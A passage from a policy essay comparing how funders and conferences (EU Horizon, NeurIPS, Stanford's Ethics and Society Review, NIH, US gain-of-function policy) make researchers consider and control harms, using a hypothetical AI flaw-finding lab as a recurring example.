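Applicants first answer a table of yes-or-no questions on topics such as human participants, personal data, animals and, since 2021, artificial intelligence. Anyone who answers yes must write a self-assessment that identifies the foreseeable ethics issues and explains how the team will deal with them. For AI, applicants must consider whether the system could stigmatise or discriminate against people, and describe concrete steps to prevent this, such as tests for bias. The plan must cover both the system's development and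 the period after deployment. *Ethics Appraisal Procedure* (Fernandez-Ranada, 2026) still presented applicants with the same question about discrimination in March 2026.

The flaw-finding lab would have to tick the box for AI, but its agents examine software, not people, and it could truthfully say that they discriminate against nobody. Its main dangers come up in other checks. Scientific reviewers consider an AI system's technical robustness, which Karatzas (2022) defines to include general safety and resistance to attack, and pass their view to the ethics experts. A separate security screening covers results that criminals or terrorists could use. The standard AI question wouldn't prompt an ethics expert to ask how the lab contains its agents, though the expert might still ask.

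Next, at least two outside experts screen the proposals that have a chance of funding. They can clear a proposal, clear it on condition that the team appoints an independent ethics adviser, or send it to a panel for a full, in-depth assessment. Full assessment is for serious or complex cases, such as research that could significantly harm the public or violate fundamental rights, or proposals from teams that may not be able to control the risks. The panel has at least five outside experts according to the Commission's 2021 presentation, and at least four according to Fernandez-Ranada's.

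The panel can impose ethics requirements. Some change the project before anyone signs the grant agreement. For example, the panel may require that the description of the work include measures to protect vulnerable participants. Others become deliverables that the team must submit during the project, such as a copy of an ethics committee's approval. If a proposal fails a second assessment, the Commission cannot fund it.

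Under Horizon 2020, the screening experts could also write requirements, which became contractual obligations. In Horizon Europe they only flag the issues, and the researchers deal with them under national and European law unless the case goes to full assessment. The Commission calls this approach "risk-based" and "trust-based". It saves much work on routine projects, such as a survey of adult volunteers, but a project with a moderately worrying AI system may get no specific requirements from anyone outside the team.

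Such a project still has duties, because the self-assessment becomes part of the grant agreement. The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) warns applicants that what they write may bind them and that officials may check it later. An NSF applicant who promises a workshop gets no such warning. But applicants can weaken these duties because they choose the wording. A team can hardly fail to "monitor the system for bias", so applicants who understand the procedure will be tempted to promise that rather than something they could fail to do, such as publishing separate error rates for men and women.

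During the project, an official may carry out an ethics check, or up to five outside experts may do a more thorough ethics review. The team must keep its approvals and other documents and produce them when asked. In severe cases the Commission can hold an ethics audit and then cut the funding or end the project, according to *Ethics Appraisal Process*, a guide from BBMRI-ERIC, a European network of biobanks. The EU can therefore check compliance with a written duty and penalise breaches, but the Commission's presentations give no figures for how often it does either.

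Applicants also have a practical reason to make their projects look routine. EU law normally gives the Commission eight months to sign grant agreements with successful applicants, but allows longer if a proposal goes to full ethics assessment. A university waiting to hire postdocs may be unhappy if a researcher's frankness about ethical issues delays the grant.

### The lie detector at the border

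Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, spent years trying to find out how the ethics procedure had dealt with the AI project iBorderCtrl. The project received €4.5 million from Horizon 2020 to build a prototype lie detector for travellers. People who wanted to enter the EU would answer questions in front of a webcam at home, and software would judge from their faces whether they were telling the truth.

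iBorderCtrl had an ethics adviser who wrote reports, and the Commission defended the project by pointing to an independent ethics evaluation. But the public could not read the evaluation. The EU General Court's *Sitzungsbericht* (2021), a summary of the case for the hearing, lists the adviser's first report among the documents that the EU's research agency had refused to release. Breyer sued the agency in March 2019.

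In December 2021 the General Court ruled partly in Patrick Breyer's favour. According to his *Transparency lawsuit against secret EU surveillance research*, the agency had to publish general discussion of the ethics and legality of automated lie detection, but could withhold the parts about iBorderCtrl's own technology, including the risk that it would stigmatise or falsely accuse people. An outsider would need those parts to judge the quality of the ethics work.

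Breyer appealed and lost in September 2023, although the Court of Justice found two errors in the General Court's reasoning, according to De Bandt's *Breyer Case*, a law firm's summary. Neither error changed the outcome, because the General Court had added both arguments only for completeness. The first error was to hold that the right of EU institutions and member states to request information about the project's results helped to protect the public interest. They have to keep that information confidential, so their access is no substitute for the public's. The second was to rely on the project's rules, which obliged participants to respect fundamental rights. The Court of Justice held that such an obligation does not create a presumption that nobody has infringed those rights, so it could not justify refusing access to documents that would let people verify compliance. The same reasoning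 would apply to a lab that signed an AI safety condition.

It is difficult to say whether the ethics procedure failed. The most damaging evidence is Breyer's account of the Commission's answers to his parliamentary questions. He says the Commission admitted that the project had not evaluated what share of people the system classed as liars, how often it was wrong, or whether it was wrong more often about some groups. These are among the first figures an ethics evaluator should want. A lie detector that wrongly flagged 5% of honest travellers would falsely accuse 50,000 in every million. Yet the Commission had also said that independent experts confirmed the project's scientific assumptions.

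Patrick Breyer says in *Breyer's lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research* that the released papers prove everyone involved knew that using the technology would be illegal and unethical. He was the plaintiff and a campaigner against surveillance, so his reading is hardly neutral. But if he is right, the ethics adviser may have done the job well by describing the problems candidly, and the project went ahead anyway. The Commission answered that iBorderCtrl was only research and that nobody planned to deploy a working system. On that view, an ethics panel could approve experiments on consenting volunteers even if border guards could never lawfully use the result. The project's own communications plan, however, parts of which the Commission had tried to black out, acknowledged that using the technology at borders would need a new legal basis and proposed approaching members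 of parliament and border authorities to encourage one.

The current procedure might treat a similar proposal more strictly. The ethics table now covers AI separately, applicants have to address discrimination, and Fernandez-Ranada lists profiling individuals as an example of a serious issue. Secrecy may be harder to fix. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, reports in *Automation on the Move* that it asked the same agency for a document summarising the ethical and legal requirements of another border project and did not get it.

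Ethics reports can be published, though. TRESSPASS, a later EU border project that Breyer also criticises, marked its 73-page *D9.5 Periodic ethical report 3* (2021) as public. Some secrecy would make sense for the flaw-finding lab, because a full account of how criminals could use its agents might help them do it. In that case, an independent expert needs to read the parts withheld from the public.

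### When a statement costs nothing to write

Pathways to Impact, the risk register and the EU self-assessment all depend on text that applicants write, and generative AI can now write it for them. Even a dull impact statement used to show that someone had spent time on the subject. Boilerplate was also fairly easy to recognise, because it would have fitted any other project equally well. An AI model can produce a statement specific to the proposal without the researcher ever thinking about the subject.

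In September 2026 UKRI announced changes to how it assesses proposals, partly in response to generative AI. UKRI (2026) lists eight measures it will introduce from October. It will use interviews or other in-person checks for "higher-risk awards", and will test letting its own staff reject some proposals before they reach reviewers. It will make more use of distributed peer review, in which applicants to a funding call review one another's proposals. It will also run a trial in which an AI assesses past applications, and compare its conclusions with the decisions people made.

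Interviews are the most promising of these for safety. A panel could ask the head of the flaw-finding lab what happens if an agent escapes at three in the morning, and follow up on the answer. Applicants can rehearse with an AI, but they would at least have to learn the plan. However, interviews take time, and UKRI also wants to cut its processing times by at least half by 2031. "Higher-risk" might also refer to a large sum of money rather than a danger to the public.

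Distributed peer review could make applicants less candid about the dangers of their projects, because the reviewers would be competing for the same money and would have an obvious reason to count those dangers against them.

The AI trial has a different limitation for statements about impact or harm. UKRI will compare the AI's conclusions with past decisions, and UKRI found that impact statements had contributed little to those decisions. An AI that agreed perfectly with the old reviewers would probably give the statements little weight too. The European Commission has been warier of using AI in evaluation. Science|Business' *AI has a place in research, but not in evaluation* reported its earlier position that AI should not evaluate Horizon Europe proposals.

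AI drafting could still improve some of what applicants write. It could have given the nanoscientists who felt unqualified a decent list of environmental and social risks in a minute, and such a list may alert a reviewer to a danger that neither the reviewer nor the applicants would have thought of. AI drafting might even make the EU's procedure stricter. An AI asked for a convincing self-assessment may well produce one that commits the team to specific tests on specific groups of people, where a wary researcher would have stayed vague. Once the grant agreement is signed, the Commission can hold the team to those commitments, even if nobody on the team has read them.

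## What did AI researchers do when they were asked to consider harm?

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the world's largest AI conferences, and a paper there can make a young researcher's career. Early in 2020 its organisers announced that every paper submitted that year must discuss its effects on society, including harmful ones. That year Stanford University also began requiring applicants to an AI funding programme to discuss their projects' possible harms with a panel of professors before they could receive grants. NSF and Britain's research councils had mostly asked about benefits, so these two schemes are a better guide to how AI researchers respond when asked about harm. Most NeurIPS authors wrote a short paragraph about a project they had already finished. At Stanford a few researchers changed their plans, and rather more said the review had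 influenced them.

### A paragraph about a finished paper

The NeurIPS organisers wanted authors to write a broader impact statement that considered "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as the good their work might do. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers submitting very theoretical papers could write that it did not apply to them. It was unclear how much the statement could affect a paper's acceptance. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that the conference promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement, but also warned that it might reject papers on ethical grounds.

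Most authors seem to have concluded that the statement didn't matter. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, 37 of whom had submitted a paper. More than three-quarters of the 37 believed that nobody had taken the statements into consideration, which would give them little reason to spend long on one. The vast majority had spent less than two hours on theirs, and 84% had written it without help from outside the team. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," one respondent commented. Another expected the statements to become a formality once authors could look to earlier papers for "inspiration". Some did value being made to think about the effects of their work. Abuhamad and Rheault recruited people through mailing lists and social media, so they may have heard mostly from those with strong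 feelings.

In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. In 10% of papers, the researchers effectively declined to write one, for example by putting "Not applicable". This was much more common in theory papers (25%) than in applied ones (2%). Three-quarters of the theory papers still contained some kind of statement, although the organisers had told theorists they could leave it out.

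The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in the paper on GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, and covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on these questions. The British nanoscientists who thought hardest about society had also recruited people for that purpose, so having such people on the team may matter more than the wording of the requirement. OpenAI might well have published much of the analysis without being asked.

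### What the authors wrote and left out

Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements, chosen at random, and sorted them by theme. The most common theme was efficiency, which appeared in 30% of statements, often as a good thing in itself. Bias or fairness appeared in 24%, robustness and reliability in 21%, privacy in 19%, and effects on jobs in only 6%. Some authors described only benefits. Others denied that there was any harm ("no one is put at disadvantage from this research"), or described the benefits at length and added a sentence at the end admitting that armies might use the method.

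One team argued that its method was unlikely to help anyone misuse the technology because it only improved on what was already possible. The lab that trains AI agents to find software flaws could make the same argument in every paper. Each new agent would be only slightly better than the last, but after five years the lab might have built something very dangerous without ever having to acknowledge the danger.

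Ashurst and colleagues tried to measure the balance between benefits and harms in the statements by counting words, a method they call crude. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, against 3.6 for synonyms of "negative", and only 37% of statements contained any synonym of "limitation". The count probably understates how much the statements favour benefits, since an author who mentions a use in healthcare usually means it as a benefit, even without the word "positive".

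The statements also contained few commitments that a funder could use. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that authors indicated who should deal with the possible harms in only 24% of statements. They sometimes named themselves, and sometimes the practitioners and companies that would use the research, or policymakers. About a fifth of the statements contained advice on using AI safely or effectively, such as checking that a model's assumptions suit the task. This advice is sensible for later users, but it doesn't commit the researchers to doing anything.

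The requirement got researchers to write about a subject they had generally ignored. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite an earlier study of influential machine learning papers, which found that authors hardly ever discussed benefits or harms to society. But there is no evidence that writing about harm changed anyone's research. Most authors appear to have written their statements near the end of their projects, partly because the organisers announced the rule when much of the work was well advanced. Later papers might have shown more effect, since their authors would have known about the question from the start, but NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after a year.

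### The checklist, and four rejected papers

The organisers of the 2021 conference replaced the statement with a checklist. They had surveyed authors, who wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. One item was "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" This was an improvement in one respect, because authors could no longer answer by listing benefits. However, the discussion now counted towards the page limit. The organisers allowed an extra page to make up for this, but authors could fill it with more results. Ashurst and colleagues add that what authors say about harm is now harder to track, because it can appear anywhere in the paper.

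Prunkl and colleagues had predicted many of the problems with the statements before anyone had analysed the full set. They argued that a good statement takes time, and that authors rushing to meet a deadline will spend that time on the paper if the statement hardly affects the paper's chances of acceptance. Researchers may also feel pressure to avoid discussing risks that threaten their employer's interests. This could affect a large share of the field, since almost two in five accepted papers had at least one author from industry. Prunkl and colleagues suggested prizes for good statements, outside experts to judge them, and perhaps rejection for bad ones. They also warned that authors write poor statements when organisers give too little guidance, but copy the guidance when organisers give too much.

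NeurIPS rejected a few papers on ethical grounds. Reviewers could flag papers that worried them, and flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a group of ethics advisers. According to Prunkl and colleagues, 13 papers reached the advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic data. Very few of the more than 9,000 submissions were affected, but those authors had to take the advisers seriously because they could lose a publication.

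A conference can refuse to publish research, but only after the research has been done. Prunkl and colleagues describe a paper on internet censorship that a leading networking conference considered in 2015. The researchers had used the browsers of thousands of people around the world to test which websites they could reach, without their knowledge or consent. After long debate, the conference published the paper with a statement at the top about the ethical problem. By then, the people whose browsers were used had already faced any risk from the study.

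### Stanford's review before the grant

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) reviews projects before they begin. It covers long-term effects on society, which US boards that review research on human subjects are not allowed to consider. Of the 22 countries covered in *International scope of biomedical research ethics review* (2024), only the US has this prohibition. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues describe the ESR procedure, which they designed and ran, in *ESR* (2021). They partnered with the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which awards a few large grants and many small "seed" grants to researchers at the university.

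Applicants send HAI a statement of at least a page along with their proposal. In the first part, they describe the risks to society, to particular groups within it and to the rest of the world. In the second, they set out principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own project applies them. For example, a team whose medical algorithm might work badly for Black patients could propose that researchers audit all such algorithms for this problem, then explain how it will collect the data for its own audit. The ESR added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and argue that it was unlikely.

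HAI reviews proposals for merit as usual and sends the ESR panel only those it wants to fund. This saves the panel from reviewing projects that won't be funded. It may also make applicants more candid, because the panel considers the dangers only after the competition is over. Merit reviewers who saw the statement could still have held it against them, though.

At least two members of the panel read each proposal, one who knows the general field and one from a different background. The panel has included computer scientists, doctors, philosophers, historians and sociologists. Each reader writes comments and rates how worrying the project is from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying ones. The researchers see the comments but not the ratings. The panel then lets some projects through and asks other teams to reply in writing or at a meeting. According to Stanford University's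 *Ethics & Society Review*, the exchange takes one to two weeks, and the researchers' replies, including any promises to reduce a risk, are added to their statement.

Finally, the panel makes its recommendation to HAI, which releases the money. The panel can advise against funding a project, but in the first year HAI kept the final say.

### What the panel asked for

The ESR reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants. It sent back all six large proposals and ten (29%) of the seed proposals at least once, including three of the seed proposals more than once. It eventually supported all 41, although at least one panelist had wanted to veto several.

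One of the large projects was to build AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether the tutors would replace teachers and which students the data would represent. It also worried that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged might concentrate on those who were likely to stay anyway and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. The researchers agreed to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, to test them with diverse groups of students, and to consult experts on fairness in education. The first commitment constrains the design, and an inspector could check it. The commitment to consult experts requires much less, since one brief conversation would arguably satisfy it.

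In another case, a team planned to build AI models that use remote sensing, meaning data collected from a distance, for example by satellite, to help protect the environment. The researchers admitted that authoritarian governments might use the models for surveillance, but argued that such governments already had the resources to collect the data needed to build their own. The panel replied that naming the danger did nothing to prevent it and suggested further work, but didn't require an answer. The flaw-finding lab could make much the same argument about criminals who already have hacking tools, and perhaps get the same response.

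A third team, which was developing a way to sense stress at work, had promised to take privacy seriously. The panel asked what exactly the team would do. After a meeting and another exchange, the researchers promised to explain the privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. Anyone could check whether they kept this promise by reading the papers, but it wouldn't stop an employer from building a stress-sensing device without the protections.

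Bernstein and colleagues compared the researchers' statements on the 35 seed proposals with the panel's comments. In 26 cases the panel raised a risk that the researchers hadn't mentioned. This is good evidence that outside readers notice risks that applicants miss or prefer not to mention. But the panel offered specific ways to reduce a risk in only six cases. Several researchers wanted more guidance, and one in medicine complained that the ESR didn't help with the hard part, deciding whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

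Many of the applicants started with hazards they already knew. In 14 of the 35 statements, they discussed matters for the human-subjects board, such as participants' consent and data security, much as the nanoscientists had written about laboratory safety. Researchers also raised dual-use risks in ten statements, and the panel did so in eight sets of comments. Loss of control over an AI system was not among the 14 themes that Bernstein and colleagues identified. The closest theme was error by the tool or its user, which researchers raised twice and the panel four times.

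### How much did the review change?

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 seed grants and received answers from 23 projects. Of the respondents, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. But among those whose proposals the panel had approved without a reply from the researchers, 37% would go through it again only if they had to.

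These results come from only 26 people. The published version, *Ethics and society review*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the share whose design was influenced. That range accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that the 12 projects that didn't answer had found the review less useful. The survey also left out the six large grants, where the panel had pressed hardest. The Stanford Daily wrongly reported that all 16 teams sent back for changes had said they would take part again voluntarily, but six of those teams never received the survey.

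"Influenced" could mean anything from a new research question to a new paragraph, but interviews with 16 of the researchers give more detail. Four could name a concrete change. One team was thinking of reorganising its whole building-sensor project around privacy, and another researcher had changed how the project worked with local experts. Six more expected the review to shape their work but said it was too early to say how, and five reported no change. The last said the review could have made a difference, but the panel's concerns were about data collection, which the team had already finished.

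There was no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of these changes the researchers would have made anyway. Bernstein and colleagues also didn't measure attitudes beforehand. A few researchers said they had applied partly because of the ethics review, and they were probably easier to persuade than the average computer scientist. However, the team had outsiders conduct the interviews, which should have made it easier for researchers to complain, and some did. An engineer whose proposal had gone back to the panel more than once described the last round as "busy work" that was never going to change the research.

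All 41 projects came from one rich university with plenty of philosophers, doctors and social scientists to sit on a panel. A small engineering college would struggle to assemble one. The review also took place before most of the research, and the interviews ended in February 2021, so we can't tell from the results whether researchers kept their promises. When they wrote, Bernstein and colleagues were still arranging to follow up through the annual reports that grantees already sent to HAI.

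### From 41 proposals to 160

The ESR has grown since then. Stanford HAI (2024) put the total at more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, with more than $67 million in funding for AI research. Bias had come up in 80% of the HAI projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. One team wanted to predict which new chemicals would be toxic, and realised from an example in the ESR's instructions that its tool could also help someone design a poison. The researchers promised to publicise the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted more. The team consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and asked the ESR for help. The ESR then began work on a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

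This is the most encouraging story about the ESR for anyone concerned with AI safety, because the researchers kept working on the danger after they had an answer that many reviewers would have accepted. But it is the ESR's own account of one project. The 2024 figures show which risks people raised, but not how many projects changed or how many promises researchers kept. An evaluation by someone outside the team would be much more useful than another hundred proposals.

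Some evidence suggests interest elsewhere, though it too comes from Stanford. Stanford University (2023) reported that other schools and programmes on campus were exploring the ESR, and that several major technology companies, which it did not name, were using it as a model. The Stanford Daily reported that some researchers have also asked the board for advice on projects outside the grant process.

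NSF also showed an interest in 2024, when it asked in its *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* how it could bring ethical, social, safety and security considerations into merit review. The ESR team advised it to ask applicants about potential harms in the broader impacts section and to recruit reviewers who could judge the answers. This would be much cheaper than a separate panel, but it would lose much of what distinguishes the ESR, because applicants would be admitting to dangers while still competing for the money, and nobody would necessarily talk to them about what they had written. NSF has since archived the request, and its five review questions still cover only benefits.

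A public funder that wanted to keep the separate panel would have to review far more proposals than Stanford does. Bernstein and colleagues think trained staff could clear about half of them before they reached the professors. European Research Council staff did similar screening under Horizon 2020. They generally checked proposals that raised no immediate ethics issues to see whether outside experts needed to look at them, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*.

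### Timing, conversation and money

The comparison can't show that asking early, talking to the researchers and holding back their money made Stanford succeed where NeurIPS failed, because the two schemes differed in many other ways. NeurIPS dealt with thousands of teams from around the world, and Stanford with a few dozen of its own. The difference in evidence also favours Stanford, because the main studies of NeurIPS assessed what authors wrote, while Bernstein and colleagues asked researchers whether the review had influenced them. Some NeurIPS authors might also have said yes if asked.

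The case for asking early is the most convincing of the three because it hardly depends on the comparison. A team can't change how it collected data it already has, as one of the Stanford researchers found even at the proposal stage. But a panel at the start can't know what the researchers will end up building. When the flaw-finding lab applies for its grant, nobody knows how capable its agents will be. Once it submits a paper, a reviewer can look at the results and ask whether the lab should release the agents at all. A funder that reviewed the project only at the start would miss the chance to ask that question.

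There is decent evidence that having someone else read the statement helps, because the panel found new risks in most of the seed proposals. It is less clear that a long exchange adds much. Among researchers whose proposals the panel sent back, 67% said the review had influenced their design, compared with 58% overall, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance. Just knowing that the panel would read the statement affected some researchers. One engineer said the team had spent a couple of hours thinking of bad ways to use its technology because it didn't want to be embarrassed by missing something obvious. Most NeurIPS authors spent less time than that, and most of those surveyed thought nobody would take any notice of their statements.

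Holding back the money ensured that everyone took part, including people who would never have volunteered. It may have achieved little else, since the panel never recommended against a grant and HAI could have overruled it. NeurIPS could have withheld publication, but for nearly all authors it chose not to make acceptance depend on the quality of the statement. Stanford's applicants, by contrast, had to satisfy reviewers before they could spend the grant. Once HAI had released the money, though, the ESR had no obvious way to make the tutoring team keep a teacher in the room.

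## How did biology and medicine make safety a condition of funding?

Unlike Stanford's panel, the US government can still enforce safety rules on biologists and doctors after it has released the money, because a university's eligibility for grants depends on how it supervises everyone on campus who does a certain kind of work. A university that wants federal money for research on people or on engineered DNA must run a committee that can stop an experiment. If the committee does its job badly, the government can cut off funding even to researchers who did nothing wrong. These rules show that a funder can make safety binding, but they have failed repeatedly, usually because compliance was poorly checked.

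### A death at Johns Hopkins

US rules for research on human subjects grew out of scandals such as the Tuskegee experiment, in which government doctors observed Black men with syphilis for decades and withheld treatment. An institution that wants federal money for such research must first assure the government that it will follow the rules. It also needs an institutional review board (IRB) of at least five people, including a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. Researchers send the board their plan and consent form. The board can approve the study, require changes or reject it, and can later stop it if it causes unexpected harm.

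On paper this is a binding condition. An inspector can check compliance by comparing the date of the board's approval with the date the first volunteer took part. The federal Office for Human Research Protections oversees the board that reviews each study. If the office loses confidence in an institution, it can suspend the institution's assurance, which halts its federally funded research on people.

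It did this to Johns Hopkins University in July 2001. A month earlier Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old who worked at the university's asthma centre, had died after inhaling a drug called hexamethonium in a study of how healthy lungs keep their airways open. The board had approved the study, but neither it nor the researchers had found articles from the 1950s that linked the drug to lung damage. When an earlier volunteer developed a cough, the lead researcher continued the study without telling the board. Federal investigators also found that the board had not discussed most new studies individually at its meetings.

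The suspension stopped nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people, except where stopping would have harmed the participants. Johns Hopkins, which received more federal research money than any other American university, called the decision unwarranted. But within days it submitted a plan to correct the problems, and the office let studies resume in stages.

However, an inspector visiting a week before Roche's death would have found an approved study and a signed consent form. Safety also depended on someone reading the old articles, which the rules couldn't guarantee. The penalty was too large for the office to use for every lapse. It stopped the work of hundreds of researchers who had no part in the hexamethonium study, which is a reason to expect officials to hesitate to use it until someone has died.

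### Why review boards ignore most AI research

A lab that trains AI agents to find software flaws would probably never deal with its university's institutional review board (IRB). IRB rules cover research about people, and boards such as Stanford's consider studies of algorithms outside their remit, as Bernstein and colleagues explain.

If the lab paid twenty programmers to compete against its agents, the board would then have a study to review. It would ask whether the programmers had consented and how the lab would protect their scores. It would not ask what the agents could do to a hospital's computers, because under federal rules boards "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research".

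The case for the rule is strongest for effects on public policy, which is the example the rule gives. A board that could weigh such effects might block a study of welfare payments because its members feared that politicians would use the results to cut the payments. The members would also be guessing about these effects. They can estimate a drug's danger to a volunteer from earlier trials, but board members such as a cardiologist or a local clergyman have no special insight into what society will do with a discovery.

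These are good reasons to keep political arguments out of a committee that can forbid research, but the rule also excludes dangers that have little to do with politics. If the flaw-finding lab posts its agent online and a criminal uses it the next day, the board has to disregard the harm because it comes from applying the results, even though it is immediate and not especially hard to foresee. Congress or the health department could narrow the exclusion. A funder that wants to act quickly would do better to set up a separate committee, as Stanford did, because IRBs lack the computer scientists and the time to do this review.

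### How one grant binds a whole campus

The rules on engineered DNA cover dangers to people outside the experiment. In 1974 a group of leading biologists, fearing that an altered microbe might escape, asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued its first guidelines for recombinant DNA research in 1976.

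Despite their name, the NIH Guidelines are compulsory for anyone who takes NIH money. NIH (2026) describes them as a term and condition of award in a comparison of the current rules with a proposed replacement. If an institution receives any NIH support for research with recombinant or synthetic DNA, the Guidelines apply to all such research there, whoever funds it. A professor whose gene-editing work is funded entirely by a private foundation must follow them if a colleague at the same institution has an NIH grant for such research.

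Each institution must register a biosafety committee with NIH. The committee reviews experiments and decides what containment they need, from an ordinary bench to a sealed laboratory. The institution must report significant accidents, illnesses and violations within 30 days. It must report some incidents immediately, such as a possible exposure to the organism in a high-containment laboratory. After a breach, NIH can suspend funds for the project and for other recombinant DNA research at the institution.

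The NIH Guidelines state a duty, assign people to check it and carry a heavy penalty, but the checkers are colleagues of the people they check, and NIH learns about most accidents only if the institution reports them. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. It then emerged that researchers running similar trials around the country had not sent NIH many of the reports of serious side effects that the Guidelines required. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a campaign group, asked biosafety committees for their minutes and found that some registered committees had hardly met.

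NIH now wants to replace the Guidelines. Under the draft it published for comment in August 2026, an official would sign a four-year assurance on the institution's behalf, subject to NIH's approval. At present, NIH only registers the committee and receives yearly updates. The draft would cover naturally occurring germs that cause human disease as well as engineered ones because, according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), its nearly 50-year-old rules no longer fit how scientists work. The draft would also let committees authorize one or a few members to approve specified types of lower-risk experiment.

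The draft's most useful change may be that institutions would have to post all their incident reports on a public website, including those about minor accidents that they would no longer have to send to NIH. Outsiders can currently get the reports that NIH holds by making a freedom of information request. With the reports online, a local newspaper could notice that a university had reported nothing for six years. The risk is that staff will report fewer accidents if they know a newspaper may read about them.

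### From a funding pause to a framework

Some experiments are so dangerous that the government has to decide whether anyone should do them. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams modified the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The work might have helped scientists recognise a dangerous strain in nature, but it might also have started a pandemic if the virus had escaped. In 2012 the government began requiring its funding agencies to review such research. The policy covered seven types of experiment on 15 listed pathogens and toxins, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or resistant to treatment.

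After a series of accidents at government laboratories, the White House went further in October 2014 and paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. A pause is a crude condition, but it is among the easiest to enforce because the funder only has to withhold money. Someone still has to decide which experiments it covers, and NIH later allowed several of the affected projects to go ahead.

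In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review framework. If a funder such as NIH thought a proposal could reasonably be expected to create or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, it had to send the proposal to a committee in the health department. The committee weighed the risks and benefits and could recommend conditions.

Review therefore depended on the funder noticing the danger in projects it already wanted to support, and the committee saw only a handful of proposals in its first five years. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, criticised the health department for giving funders no clear standard for "reasonably anticipated". That month the department's inspector general published an audit of one project that NIH had decided not to refer for review.

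### EcoHealth Alliance and the tenfold rule

The project belonged to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studied how viruses pass from animals to people. From 2014, NIH paid EcoHealth to study bat coronaviruses, and it passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Scientists there combined parts of different bat viruses to see which could infect human cells.

NIH decided in 2016 that the 2014 pause did not cover this work, but it added a condition that EcoHealth had suggested. If one of the combined viruses grew more than ten times as well as the original, the researchers had to stop and tell NIH at once. Compliance with this condition is unusually easy to check because it specifies a quantity, a threshold and an action. A grant to the flaw-finding lab could likewise require it to stop and report if an agent breaks into more than a given share of the test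 systems.

The condition still failed. In an experiment on mice with human-like receptors, one of the combined viruses grew far more than ten times as much as the original in the first days. NIH later said that EcoHealth had not reported this immediately. EcoHealth replied that it had described the work in its April 2018 progress report, that the figures measured genetic material rather than live virus, and that the difference had disappeared by the end of the experiment. The condition had not specified how or when to measure growth. EcoHealth also submitted its next progress report almost two years late, and the inspector general blamed both NIH and EcoHealth for not following up.

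NIH had ended the grant in April 2020, amid political attacks on the Wuhan institute, and the inspector general found that NIH had not followed proper procedures. When NIH later asked for the Wuhan laboratory's notebooks, EcoHealth could not produce them. In May 2024 the health department suspended EcoHealth from federal funding, and in January 2025 it debarred the organisation and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years. NIH has said that the viruses in these experiments could not have become the virus that causes COVID-19 because they were too distantly related to it.

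Debarment is a severe penalty for an organisation that depends on grants, but it came almost seven years after the report of April 2018, too late to make the experiment safer. NIH had a precise duty to enforce and eventually imposed a punishment, but in the meantime it relied on a grantee's reports about a subcontractor's laboratory on another continent. An AI funder would have the same problem with a university that trained its agents through a partner abroad, unless the award gave the funder direct access to the partner's records.

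### A ban, and a penalty before the rules

In May 2024 the Biden administration merged the 2012 policy, the 2017 framework and a 2014 policy on universities' duties into a single policy. Researchers and their universities would identify risky projects first, so the system would no longer depend on the funder alone. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. In an executive order the day before, President Trump told the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days and told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research in the meantime. Agencies also had to add new terms to life-science awards, and a recipient that violated them could lose eligibility for up to five years, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the order.

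The replacement arrived more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for research that could cause serious harm to society through any of seven outcomes. These include making a biological agent more harmful, helping it evade vaccines or spread more easily, and recreating an extinct one. The seven outcomes are almost the same as the seven types of experiment in the 2012 policy. But the new policy drops the list of 15 pathogens and toxins and no longer allows research that meets the definition to be approved.

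A lead researcher must attest in writing whether a proposal falls under the definition, and a university official must certify that the proposal is accurate. If the project might produce one of the outcomes, the researcher and the university's own review committee assess the risks and write a plan to reduce them. A single government-wide review body then advises the funder, normally within 90 days. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers say the policy does not apply to them. Such audits would help catch researchers who say so only because it is convenient, but the policy does not require the body to do any.

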